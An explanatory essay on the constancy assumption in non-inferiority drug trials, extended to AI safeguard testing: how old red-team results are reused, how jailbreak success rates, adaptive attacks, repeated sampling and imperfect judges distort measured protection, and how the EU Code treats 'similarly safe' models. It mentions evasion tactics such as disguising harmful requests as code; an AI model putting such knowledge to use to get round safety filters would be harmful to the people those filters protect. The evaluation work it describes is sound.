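Synthesis makes better use of the data if warfarin's effect has not changed. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues derive a formula for what happens if it has. It gives the type I error rate, which for the "better than placebo" criterion is the chance that a drug with no effect will pass. For these two methods the formula reduces to

Φ( (λ × γ_CP,H − K) / S )

γ_CP,H is the historical effect, −1.02, and S is √(SE_H² + SE_N²), or 0.265. K is how far below zero the combined estimate must fall for the drug to pass. It is 1.96 × 0.265 = 0.520 for the synthesis method and 1.96 × 0.370 = 0.725 for the 95-95 method. Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability using the normal distribution.

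Suppose warfarin has lost a quarter of its log effect, so λ is −0.25. A useless drug is then only 0.765 worse than warfarin on the log scale, but the analysis still adds −1.02. On average the useless drug appears to have an effect of 0.765 − 1.02 = −0.255. Under synthesis it needs only another 0.265 of luck to pass, which is one standard error:

- Synthesis: (0.255 − 0.520) / 0.265 = −1.00, a probability of 15.9%
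- 95-95: (0.255 − 0.725) / 0.265 = −1.77, a probability of 3.8%

If warfarin has lost half its log effect, the useless drug gets an undeserved 0.51:

- Synthesis: (0.51 − 0.520) / 0.265 = −0.04, a probability of 48.5%
- 95-95: (0.51 − 0.725) / 0.265 = −0.81, a probability of 20.9%

The table adds the two extremes.

| Warfarin's log effect lost | Warfarin's true risk ratio | Useless drug passes, synthesis | Useless drug passes, 95-95 |
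|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| A quarter | 0.47 | 15.9% | 3.8% |
| Half | 0.60 | 48.5% | 20.9% |
| All | 1.00 | 97% | 87% |

These percentages depend on the FDA's standard error of 0.154, which seems inconsistent with its own confidence interval for warfarin. That interval, 0.248 to 0.527, would normally imply a standard error of about 0.19. With that figure, the pattern is the same, but the rates for losses of a quarter and of a half become 14% and 42% for synthesis, and 3% and 16% for 95-95.

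The 95-95 method keeps the error rate at or below 2.5% as long as warfarin has lost no more than about 20% of its log effect and so still prevents at least 56% of strokes. The FDA calls the larger standard error an allowance for "minor deviations from constancy", which is a fair description for these trials.

A bigger new trial makes the problem worse. With 400 events instead of the 88 in SPORTIF V, SE_N would be about 0.10. If warfarin had lost a quarter of its log effect, a useless drug would then pass 28% of the time under synthesis and 9% under 95-95. If warfarin had lost half, the rates would be 79% and 53%. More patients reduce random error, so the drug needs a smaller apparent benefit to pass, but the 0.255 or 0.51 wrongly credited to it stays the same.

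More historical data can also weaken the protection. The 95-95 allowance comes from the width of the historical interval, which is narrow when the old trials were large, even if medicine has changed a lot since. If SE_H were half as large, a useless drug would pass the 95-95 test 8% of the time if a quarter of the effect had been lost and 39% of the time if half had, about double the rates in the table. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues make this criticism more generally, saying the method may be a poor choice when the old estimate is precise but unlikely to apply to the new population.

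### Discounting the historical effect

An investigator who suspects that the active control has become less effective can reduce the historical estimate of its effect, which the FDA calls discounting. The FDA advises against an automatic rule such as "take half" and recommends basing the discount on a specific concern and whatever data exist. For example, if the old trials found a smaller effect in women than in men, and the new trial enrolled many more women, the investigator could adjust M1 for the new mix. Other facts, such as a close pharmacological similarity between the two drugs, can reduce the need for caution.

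The simplest version is bias-adjusted synthesis. The investigator assumes a value for λ, called λ₁, and multiplies both the historical effect and its standard error by (1 + λ₁). With λ₁ = −0.25, a 25% discount, warfarin's effect becomes −0.765 and its standard error 0.116. The statistic for testing whether ximelagatran is better than placebo is then −0.436 / 0.245 = −1.78, and the drug no longer passes. It passes only if the discount is no more than about 20%.

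Shrinking the standard error is a little odd, because it treats the discounted effect as more precisely known than the original. Odem-Davis and Fleming (2013), in *Adjusting for unknown bias in non-inferiority clinical trials*, are concerned that historical estimates of the active control effect are often biased. Their method, as Olivas-Martinez and colleagues describe it, shrinks the effect but leaves the standard error unchanged. For ximelagatran this gives −0.436 / 0.265 = −1.64, a slightly stricter result.

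Both methods control the error rate if the true loss is no larger than the assumed one. If the investigators allow for a loss of a quarter and the true loss is half, a useless drug passes about 18% of the time under bias-adjusted synthesis and 14% under the Odem-Davis method. Both rates are much lower than 48.5%, but far above the intended 2.5%.

Requiring a new drug to keep part of the active control's effect has a similar result. In the synthesis method, "ximelagatran keeps half of warfarin's effect" and "ximelagatran beats placebo even if warfarin has lost half of its effect" require the same calculation. In both cases the investigator adds half of −1.02, and the statistic is −0.789. The statistician Steven Snapinn argued in 2004 that the real purpose of M2, the largest acceptable loss of effect, is to strengthen the evidence that the new drug is better than placebo. Olivas-Martinez and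 colleagues prefer to keep the two adjustments separate, because doctors may have their own reasons for wanting a drug to keep half of the effect, and an investigator may also need to allow for a weaker active control.

### Designing a trial against cabotegravir

Olivas-Martinez and colleagues apply these methods to a future trial of an HIV prevention drug among women in sub-Saharan Africa. Cabotegravir, which was the new drug in HPTN 084, would be the active control. Its estimated efficacy against placebo is 92.8% (95% interval 76.1% to 97.8%). To keep half of that effect on the log scale, the drug being tested would have to prevent at least 73.2% of infections.

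They doubt that this requirement is always sensible. A drug that prevented 60% of infections and was cheap or easy to take might do a lot of good, but it would not meet the requirement. Earlier placebo-controlled trials of HIV prevention drugs had to show an efficacy of at least 30%, so the second criterion in their design is that the new drug must prevent at least 30% of the infections that would have occurred on placebo. A drug could meet this criterion while keeping as little as 13.6% of cabotegravir's log effect.

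The design assumes that the new drug's true efficacy is 95%, that 3% of women on placebo would become infected each year, and that each woman is followed for two years, with 7.5% dropping out each year. The trial is large enough to give the new drug a 90% chance of passing if constancy holds. The two discounted methods set λ₁ to −0.23, which lowers cabotegravir's assumed efficacy to 86.8%, one standard error below the estimate. The 0-95 method uses the historical estimate with no allowance for uncertainty.

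For each method, the table gives the lowest true efficacy of cabotegravir at which the method still keeps the error rate to 2.5%, and the number of participants it needs.

| Method | Lowest efficacy, keep half | Participants | Lowest efficacy, prevent 30% | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-95 | 94.9% | 5,046 | 95.3% | 2,502 |
| Synthesis | 92.8% | 7,208 | 92.8% | 4,324 |
| Bias-adjusted synthesis | 86.8% | 10,090 | 86.8% | 7,208 |
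| Odem-Davis | 84.3% | 12,012 | 83.2% | 14,514 |
| 95-95 | 85.9% | 15,516 | 88.8% | 14,414 |

The synthesis method's error rate exceeds 2.5% if cabotegravir is even slightly less effective than 92.8%. The 0-95 method fails even under constancy. Protecting against a fall in cabotegravir's effectiveness to about 86% requires thousands more participants, because both drugs would work so well that infections would be rare. Researchers would expect only 52 infections in the 95-95 trial of 15,516 women.

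The 95-95 method does poorly in this comparison. Under the first criterion, the Odem-Davis method allows for a slightly less effective cabotegravir than 95-95 does and needs about 3,500 fewer women. Under the second, bias-adjusted synthesis allows for a lower efficacy than 95-95 does and needs half as many women. An explicit discount can therefore require fewer participants than a wide safety allowance that happens to come from the size of the old trials.

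The comparison depends on whether −0.23 is a reasonable discount, which the cabotegravir data cannot show. A discount of a quarter would not have covered the collapse of the daily tablet's effect in FEM-PrEP and VOICE. Cabotegravir may need a smaller discount than the tablet because an injection depends less on patients' memory, but that is a judgement about patients and clinics.

Constancy can also fail in the other direction. If cabotegravir really has an efficacy of 94.7%, keeping half of its effect is harder. Under the 95-95 method, the new drug's chance of passing falls from 90% to 70%, even though its efficacy is still 95%.

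Investigators usually calculate the size of a trial as if the historical estimate were exact. For the 95-95 method and the first criterion, this gives 11,012 participants, but the true chance of success is 83%, not the intended 90%, after accounting for the uncertainty about cabotegravir. If a new drug has an efficacy of 90%, most of the methods cannot give a 90% chance of success however many women enroll, because a larger trial adds no information about how cabotegravir compares with placebo.

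### Changing the margin after seeing the data

Investigators have to choose all of these discounts before the trial, when they know least about whether the new patients resemble the old ones. *Detecting and accounting for violations of the constancy assumption* (Koopmeiners and Hobbs, 2018) proposes using data from the new trial to adjust the margin.

One proposed method uses a Bayesian hierarchical model, which treats the old and new trials as related but not identical and estimates from the data how similar they are. The model gives a probability that constancy holds. If the evidence suggests that it does not, the procedure adjusts the margin. In simulations, this controlled the error rate when constancy failed and had as much power as the standard approach when constancy held. The worked example is a trial of raltegravir, an HIV drug.

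The method is appealing because it avoids adding protection that turns out to be unnecessary. But the new trial still has no placebo group, and the stroke rate on warfarin in SPORTIF V could not show how well warfarin was working. A model can make up for the missing placebo group only with further assumptions about the patients' risk without treatment, so good results in simulations depend on how the simulated trials break constancy.

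The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages changing a margin after the trial, because it is hard to show that the results did not influence the choice. The FDA accepts adjustments for patient characteristics but says investigators must specify the characteristics and the method in advance. A Bayesian rule could meet this requirement if the investigators wrote down the whole procedure before the trial and left only the numbers to fill in.

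### The dispute over a stricter standard

Statisticians in the drug industry objected to much of this when the FDA published its draft guidance in 2010. In *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI) argued for a single standard of proof. A placebo-controlled trial has to show only that a drug's effect is greater than zero, so in EFSPI's view a trial against an active control should have to rule out only a loss of M1, the control's whole assumed effect, and not a loss of the smaller M2 as well.

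EFSPI added that if patients should not lose half the benefit of an existing treatment, the extra requirement should apply however a new drug is tested. Under the draft, a company that managed to run a placebo-controlled trial would not have to show that its drug kept any particular share of the existing treatment's effect. EFSPI also considered the 95-95 method overly conservative and recommended synthesis. It argued that synthesis is either valid or not, and asked why the FDA would accept it for M2 but not for M1.

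Drug companies complained about M2 too. According to Pink Sheet's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, a trade press report, AstraZeneca called the definition "hopelessly subjective" and warned that it could keep better drugs off the market. Pfizer wanted to keep clinical judgement but asked for an open process in which companies and the FDA could agree on values. The agency left the definition unchanged in its final 2016 guidance.

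The FDA has two separate reasons for setting strict margins. First, the active control's effect is taken from earlier trials and may be wrong. If the margin is larger than the control's real effect in the new trial, the FDA may approve a drug that does nothing. Second, the FDA considers the ethical objection to a placebo group to be also a reason why a new drug should not usually lose most of the existing treatment's effect. It cites a 1995 policy statement that requires new treatments for life-threatening or seriously contagious diseases to be as effective as the approved alternatives.

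On the first reason, the error rates for warfarin partly support each side. EFSPI itself said that the important quantity is the probability of declaring an ineffective drug effective. In a placebo-controlled trial that probability is 2.5%, regardless of any change in the effects of older drugs. With synthesis and no discount, it is 2.5% only if constancy holds, and about 16% if the control has lost a quarter of its effect. Holding both kinds of trial to the same standard of proof therefore requires some allowance for a weaker control. EFSPI accepted this in principle, and said that discounting M1 might be justified. But if constancy holds, the 95-95 method has an error rate of 0.3%, about an eighth of the rate in a placebo-controlled trial, so the industry's complaint is justified in that case.

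The second reason does not depend on constancy, and EFSPI's objection is harder to answer here. The FDA's argument about not depriving patients of an effective treatment applies equally to a new drug that was tested against placebo in another group of patients and will then compete with the existing treatment.

EFSPI had complained that parts of the draft guidance made the fixed-margin method sound immune to failures of constancy. In the final 2016 guidance, the FDA said that both the fixed-margin and synthesis methods "rely crucially" on the constancy assumption. It still recommends a fixed margin for showing that a drug has any effect, but says synthesis may be suitable for M2 if investigators justify constancy carefully and allow for departures from it where necessary.

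### The European draft of 2025

The European Medicines Agency held a public consultation on its *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) from 13 November 2025 to 31 May 2026. In August 2026, the agency's page still listed the guideline as a draft. When it is adopted, it will replace two European documents from 2000 and 2005.

The draft deals with expected failures of constancy more directly than the FDA's guidance does. It says that if investigators expect the new population to differ from the old one, but the difference seems acceptable, they should choose a stricter margin to compensate. The agency says that comparing the two populations after the trial matters most when the result is borderline.

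The agency gives an example in which an active control improved a score by 13 points over placebo, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16. The largest possible margin is 10, the lower end of that interval. The agency then supposes that the new drug should keep at least 60% of that 10-point benefit, which reduces the margin to 4. The smaller margin also gives protection if constancy fails. The control's real effect could fall from 13 points to 4 in the new trial, and a drug less than 4 points worse than the control would still be better than placebo. With a margin of 10, the effect could fall only to 10.

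In the example, the new drug scores 5 points better than the active control, with an interval from −1 to 11, so it passes. Both methods estimate a benefit over placebo of 18 points, with an interval from 11.3 to 24.7 for synthesis and from 9.0 to 27.0 for the fixed margin. The agency does not regard the fixed margin's extra width as enough protection by itself. The extra width depends on the new trial's standard error, which nobody knows in advance, and it may be too small for the actual failure of the constancy assumption. Investigators must also preserve a fraction of the control's effect, usually with the fixed margin and always with synthesis.

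This is close to Snapinn's view of M2 as insurance against a weaker control. The agency separates that purpose from the clinical one. It points out that losing half the effect of a drug that is far better than placebo could be a serious harm, so a fixed percentage does not show that a loss is acceptable to patients. Investigators who want to claim the new drug is nearly as good as the old one need to justify the margin by what the difference would mean for people with the disease.

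The FDA allows a wider M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects or some other important benefit, but the European Medicines Agency would not let investigators widen the margin for benefits they only expect. It would have them first show that the drug works, then show the other benefit in the same trial, and regulators would weigh the two afterwards.

Investigators sometimes break constancy on purpose, for example when the old trials' method of counting patients who started another medicine no longer answers the question regulators care about. The agency considers answering the right question more important than matching the old trials. But it expects the investigators to estimate, under a range of plausible scenarios, how much the mismatch could raise the chance of a false success, and to set the margin accordingly. It gives no formula for this, so two companies with the same concern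 could arrive at different margins.

If the active control's effect has varied widely between trials, no margin is convincing, so the agency may want a third group on placebo or proof that the new drug beats the active control. The agency also rules out choosing a margin to suit the number of patients a company can afford to enroll. If a trial of feasible size cannot exclude an important loss of benefit, the investigators should say that they cannot show efficacy to the expected standard.

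## The same assumption in AI safeguard testing

The FDA judged ximelagatran partly on evidence from patients who had taken warfarin or a placebo about a decade earlier. An AI developer does much the same when it judges a new product partly on an old red-team campaign. The table pairs the parts of a non-inferiority trial with their counterparts in safeguard testing. Its example is the hypothetical filter that cut successful attacks on an English-language chatbot from 40% to 2%.

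| Non-inferiority trial | Safeguard testing | The filter example |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | The model without the safeguard | Chatbot with the filter off, 40% |
| Active control | The safeguard already tested | Last year's filter, 2% |
| Active control effect | Safeguard effect | 38 percentage points |
| Historical trial | The earlier red-team campaign | Last year's 1,000 attempts, with the filter off and on |
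| New drug | A new safeguard or model version | This year's filter |
| New trial | A test of the new version against the old | Both filters, attacked side by side |
| Patients in the new trial | The deployment population | The agent's users and attackers, in six languages |

The company can move last year's filter to the agent unchanged and assume, without making a new comparison, that the 38 points still apply. This is like giving warfarin to a kind of patient that no trial enrolled. The claim that the 38 points still apply then depends entirely on constancy.

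The company can also write a new filter and compare it with the old one. If the attack success rate is 3 percentage points higher with the new filter, the company subtracts 3 from the old filter's 38-point reduction and concludes that the new filter lowers the rate by 35 points compared with no filter. Non-inferiority trials use this arithmetic. But if attackers have learned to get round the old filter, so that it now lowers the rate by only 3 points, the same 3-point gap means that the new filter does nothing.

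Many releases involve both kinds of reuse, for example when a company replaces its model, shows that the new one is about as safe as the old, and sells it in new countries.

### Seven premises

The full argument for reusing an old result goes like this:

1. The earlier campaign measured the safeguard effect accurately for the requests, attackers and product it covered.
2. The campaign was hard enough to expose a weak safeguard.
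3. The new deployment uses the same safeguard, with the same settings and the same information to work from.
4. The safeguard effect, on a stated scale, is as large for the new users, languages and products as it was for the old ones.
5. The effect is as large against today's attackers, and the model behaves in use as it did in the test.
6. The developer knows roughly how often the new deployment would cause harm without the safeguard.
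7. If the model or the safeguard has changed, a direct comparison shows that the new version is worse than the old one by no more than a set margin.

If all these premises are true, the developer can calculate a harm rate for the new deployment and decide whether it is acceptable. The constancy assumption is that the effect is as large in the new population and against today's attackers as it was in the original test. The developer can check some of the other premises from its own records, for instance by comparing the filter's settings or rescoring old transcripts.

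The premise that the safeguard is the same can fail even if nobody has changed the code. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested a defence called ECSO against harmful requests that attackers had disguised, for example as computer code. In one test procedure, the defence received the original request in plain form, while in a more realistic one it received only what the attacker sent. For one Gemini model and requests disguised as code, ECSO appeared to lower the attack success rate by 63 percentage points under the first procedure and by 3 under the second. The researchers retested seven combinations of model and attack under the realistic procedure, and four showed no significant effect. The two procedures agreed for only one combination, with reductions of 27 and 24 points. A developer who reused the 63-point figure would greatly overestimate the protection, even if its users and attackers were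 the same as in the test.

A test may also attribute one safeguard's effect to another. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) studied biology assistants that added safety controls to an outside provider's model. Two set-ups using an Opus model separated dangerous requests from legitimate ones well. A later breakdown attributed 55.3 points of that separation to the provider's own blocking, and −4.3 and 0.0 points to the added controls. A company that moved either control to a model without such blocking would get almost no benefit. The study recommends evaluating the whole route users take to the model instead of a single named component.

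### Which effect stays the same

Developers, like clinical investigators, have to say whether they expect a ratio or a difference to stay constant. In a hypothetical example, a safeguard cut the harm rate from 20% to 2% in an earlier campaign, and the unprotected rate in a new population is 60%.

| What stays the same | Value in the earlier campaign | Predicted harm rate with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
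| Risk ratio | 2/20 = 0.10 | 6% |
| Odds ratio | (2/98) / (20/80) = 0.082 | 11% |
| Difference | 20 − 2 = 18 points | 42% |

Odds are the number of harmful results for each harmless one. In the new population, the odds without the safeguard are 60/40 = 1.5. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.082 gives odds of about 0.122 with the safeguard, which is a harm rate of 11%.

The risk ratio also depends on which outcome the developer counts. In the earlier campaign, the share of safe replies rose from 80% to 98%, a ratio of 1.225. If that ratio stays constant, the share of safe replies in the new population rises from 40% to 49%, so the predicted harm rate is 51%, compared with 6% if the ratio of harmful replies stays constant. A constant odds ratio predicts 11% whichever outcome the developer counts.

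How a safeguard works suggests which measure is likely to stay constant. If a filter catches nine in ten harmful replies of every kind, the risk ratio should stay constant. If it catches one kind of attack and misses the rest, and that attack makes up the same share of requests everywhere, the risk difference should stay constant. Training that makes a model somewhat less willing to answer may keep the odds ratio closer to constant. Most developers don't understand their safeguards well enough to choose a measure on this basis alone.

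*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports measured results for a Qwen model on 100 harmful behaviours, with and without a defence that works on both the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Unlike static attacks, adaptive attacks change in response to the defence as they proceed.

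| Attack | Succeeded, undefended | Succeeded, defended | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 33 | 11 | 22 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Attacker who never sees the replies | 70 | 41 | 29 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Adaptive | 72 | 48 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Suppose a developer had only the static results and knew that adaptive attackers succeed 72 times without the defence. The developer would predict 24 successes with the defence if they assumed a constant risk ratio, 39 if they assumed a constant odds ratio, and 50 if they assumed a constant difference. The actual number was 48. The relative effect deviation λ is about +0.09 for the difference, −0.26 for the log odds ratio and −0.63 for the log risk ratio. So the safeguard effect either stayed about the same or shrank by nearly two-thirds, depending on the scale.

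The difference is still not the right scale in general. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), adding a guard model, a separate model that screens for harmful content, cut attack success from 74% to 3%, a drop of 71 percentage points. The same drop is impossible in any population where attackers succeed less than 71% of the time without the guard model. Most of the other safeguards in that study had no clear effect on any scale.

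*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports safety effects as a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine. It is the average number of cases needed to produce one additional harmful result, or 1 divided by the difference in rates. The paper uses this measure partly because people without specialist training can understand it. The same calculation works for benefits. With the invented figures, the safeguard prevents one harmful result for every 5.6 requests in the earlier campaign and, if the risk ratio holds, one for every 1.9 in the new population. However, the number changes with the unprotected rate.

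Because unprotected rates differ, the chatbot with the better safeguard score also isn't always the safer one. Suppose one chatbot's safeguard cuts its harm rate from 20% to 2%, and a second chatbot's cuts it from 60% to 4%. The second has the better risk ratio (0.07 against 0.10) but twice the harm rate.

### When two attack success rates measure the same thing

A developer can compare an old rate with a new one only if both campaigns measured the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own quantity.

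They make the underlying quantity precise by defining a threat model with three parts: what counts as a success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions of the attack, including the attackers' resources and knowledge of the system.

Many published success rates measure the share of goals that attackers achieved, not the share of attempts that worked, so more tries can produce a higher rate. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack got 392 replies to each harmful prompt and succeeded if the reply that looked most harmful passed the scoring rule. The older attack got only one reply. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

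Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 plain prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study had reported success rates of 31% for one try at the same prompts and 88% for the best of 17 specialised attacks. The two studies used different scoring systems, but most of the apparent power of the specialised attacks may come from repetition.

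Repeated attempts can make the hypothetical filter look broken. If attackers make 50 attempts at each goal, and each attempt independently has a 2% chance of succeeding with the filter on, they will achieve 64% of their goals. With the filter off, they will achieve practically all of them. The difference is 36 percentage points, close to the original 38, but the risk ratio has risen from 0.05 to 0.64. Someone who compared last year's 2% with this year's 64% would think the filter had become much less effective, although it was blocking attempts exactly as well as before.

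The rule for scoring replies can also distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that an imperfect judge, whether a person or a program, will report on average:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% scores the filter test. The true success rates are 40% without the filter and 2% with it, but the measured rates are 54% and 31.2%. The difference shrinks from 38 percentage points to 22.8, and the filter appears to stop 42% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, when it really stops 95%.

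If the judge makes the same errors in the new population, the difference shrinks by the same factor there, so the differences from the two campaigns can still be compared fairly. Comparing risk ratios is not fair, because false positives push the ratio towards 1 by an amount that depends on the unprotected rate. A judge whose errors vary is a harder problem. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attackers truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each system. If the systems were the same model without and with a safeguard, the test would show a 14-point effect when the true effect was zero.

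Scoring rules in current use differ widely. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared several of them. One counts a reply as a success if it contains none of 37 refusal phrases. Under another, a language model rates harm from 1 to 5, and a 3 or above counts as a success. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 3 of 1,040 replies to one type of attack, and none of those 3 was among the 48 that the study had labelled as real successes. The tool is designed to detect toxic language, and most of the successful replies gave harmful instructions in polite wording. How missing scores are handled can also matter. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, some graders refused to score harmful material, and those refusals would have shifted the attack success rates by 7 to 9 points.

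The prompts may not fit the harm that the test is supposed to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test for banned political activity. They judged that answering only one would clearly break the provider's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. A safeguard that refuses such prompts gets credit for preventing harm when it has only made the product less useful.

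### How developers use earlier results

Some developers present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a red-team campaign can support one. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and members of a red team try to get the model to fulfil them. The developer plots how many requests each member gets fulfilled against the time spent, adjusts these curves for separately tested measures such as banning accounts, and fits a smooth trend. It uses the result to argue that the expected large-scale harm from the assistant stays below a threshold.

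This approach is more informative than a single attack success rate because it shows how much work an attacker must do. The curve can show how the risk of failure differs between an attacker who gives up after an hour and one who persists for a month. But the argument still depends on using the red team's attempts to predict what real attackers will do. A developer who reuses the curves a year later also assumes that the same number of hours still produces the same number of harmful answers.

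Companies can also use data from earlier deployments as evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' published safety policies, quotes one company that lists the prevalence of jailbreaks "in historical deployments" among its evidence for safeguards. Such data have a clear advantage over laboratory tests because they come from real users, but they describe the earlier product's users and attackers and include only the jailbreaks that somebody noticed. The same review gave xAI's policy a score of 10% for proof that its deployment measures are sufficient, because the company promised to keep evaluating robustness but gave too little detail on how.

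The AI Security Institute recommends a five-step process that would make such reuse easier to judge:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep attackers from gaining access at all, and some maintain the others over time.
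3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red-teaming or existing sets of test prompts.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on doing so.

The first step is the most useful to a later reader. If a developer wrote down that its safeguard had to stop amateurs working in English through a chat window, the reader can see that the original claim doesn't cover an agent that works in six languages. The last step makes the retesting plan part of the case for safety, so an old result without one is incomplete evidence even for the original product.

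### The European rule on "similarly safe" models

The European Union has written a form of non-inferiority into its guidance for AI companies. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which may create "systemic risks" such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers these duties. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and describes it, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

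The Code permits reuse in general terms. A provider must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, but it doesn't have to repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Deciding which parts are still appropriate requires a judgement about constancy.

A more specific provision lets a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular systemic risk. The reference model must meet three conditions:

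- It went on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The provider has enough information about its design, capabilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must meet three more:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
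- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences, including in safeguards and in access to tools, that the provider could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

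The benchmark condition is mainly a test of dangerous capability, so a lower score is better. That makes sense if the reference model was safe because it could not do much damage. A model with no more knowledge of how to make weapons will be about as harmless, whoever uses it. But if the reference model was acceptable because its safeguards worked, equal capability shows only that the new model is about as dangerous without safeguards as the old one. The provider still has to argue that the safeguards work as well as before. For that, the Code requires that there be no *known* differences, but as in clinical trials, the difference that matters may be one that nobody recorded.

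None of these conditions directly requires new measurements from the deployment population, but other parts of the Code impose some indirect requirements. Its general rules for model evaluation, which apply to the benchmarks, call for external validity, meaning that results should hold outside the test. They also require providers to match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model the tools it is expected to have in use. A provider must explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and update its report if that use changes materially. So a company that sold an old chatbot model as an agent would have to look again, but it would have a good deal of discretion over how closely to look at, say, the languages of its new customers.

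The provider of a "similarly safe" model does not have to commission independent external evaluations, update its report every six months or publish a summary of the report. It also does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues intend the rules to be proportionate, and repeating every test on a slightly smaller version of a safe model would waste scarce expertise. But outside tests of a model with and without its safeguards are among the best ways to discover that the safeguard effect has shrunk.

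The provider keeps most of its own duties. It must give its internal teams adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the least protected version. If the comparison between models is uncertain, it must allow a wide enough safety margin. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### Bio-creep

Statisticians call the loss of effect that can build up when each new treatment becomes the active control for the next bio-creep. Suppose each version of a safeguard keeps 90% of the previous version's effect on the logarithmic scale. After five steps, the safeguard keeps 0.9⁵ = 59% of the original effect. The table applies this to the hypothetical filter, with the unprotected rate fixed at 40%.

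| Version | Share of original log effect | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 81% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 66% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 59% | 6.8% |

No single step adds more than 1.3 percentage points, but the last version lets through more than three times as many attacks as the original, even though the constancy assumption holds throughout. If a move to a new population also removes a quarter of the remaining log effect, 44% of the original log effect is left and the attack success rate rises to 10.6%, even if the unprotected rate is still 40%.

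These figures show what such a margin would permit, not what developers usually do. Many new versions have stronger safeguards than the old ones, in which case the effect grows. But developers have a reason to accept small losses, because strict safeguards also refuse harmless requests. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* measured these false refusals on 250 safe prompts designed to look dangerous. A simple reminder to behave responsibly cut attack success by 11.7 points for each percentage point of extra false refusals, while the full layered defence cut it by only 2.9. A product team could reasonably give up a little of that protection to annoy fewer customers, and could make the same choice at every release.

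The European Code offers some protection against this. A reference model must have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code, so a provider probably cannot use a model that received the "similarly safe" exemptions as the reference for the next one. The wording leaves some doubt, because an exempt model also goes through most of the assessment. Developers can avoid the problem more simply by comparing every version with the original safeguard, or with no safeguard.

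### Testing without the safeguard

In medicine, ethics usually rules out comparing a treatment with no treatment, but AI developers can often make the equivalent comparison for a safeguard. They can switch off a filter in a closed test, attack the undefended model and keep the harmful replies from getting out. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* included an undefended model in its tests, so it could report that most of its safeguards had no clear effect.

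Such a test has one advantage over a placebo-controlled trial: the testers can send the same prompt to the model with and without the safeguard, whereas a patient cannot both take and not take a drug for the same heart attack. The European Code uses this advantage by asking providers to report how risks compare when the safeguards are in place and when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities.

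Removing the safeguard is sometimes difficult. A company that buys access to a model may be unable to switch off the provider's own blocking. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, that blocking accounted for nearly all of the apparent benefit. When the safeguard comes from training rather than a separate filter, the version without it is a separate model that may differ in other ways too.

A larger limit is that developers can add the missing group, which uses the unprotected model, only among testers. Nobody can responsibly release an unprotected model to real attackers to find out how much harm the safeguard prevents. A closed test measures the safeguard's effect on the requests and attacks that the testers thought of, and applying that result to the deployment population still depends on the constancy assumption.

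Records of actual use help narrow that gap. At a July 2026 meeting, the EU's AI Office explained to companies how data on use after release can complement their pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data can show which languages people use and which attacks they attempt, so the developer can test the bare model on similar requests. But the harm rate in those records comes only from people who used the protected system. As with the stroke rate on warfarin in SPORTIF V, a low rate may mean that the safeguard works well or that few people have seriously tried to defeat it.

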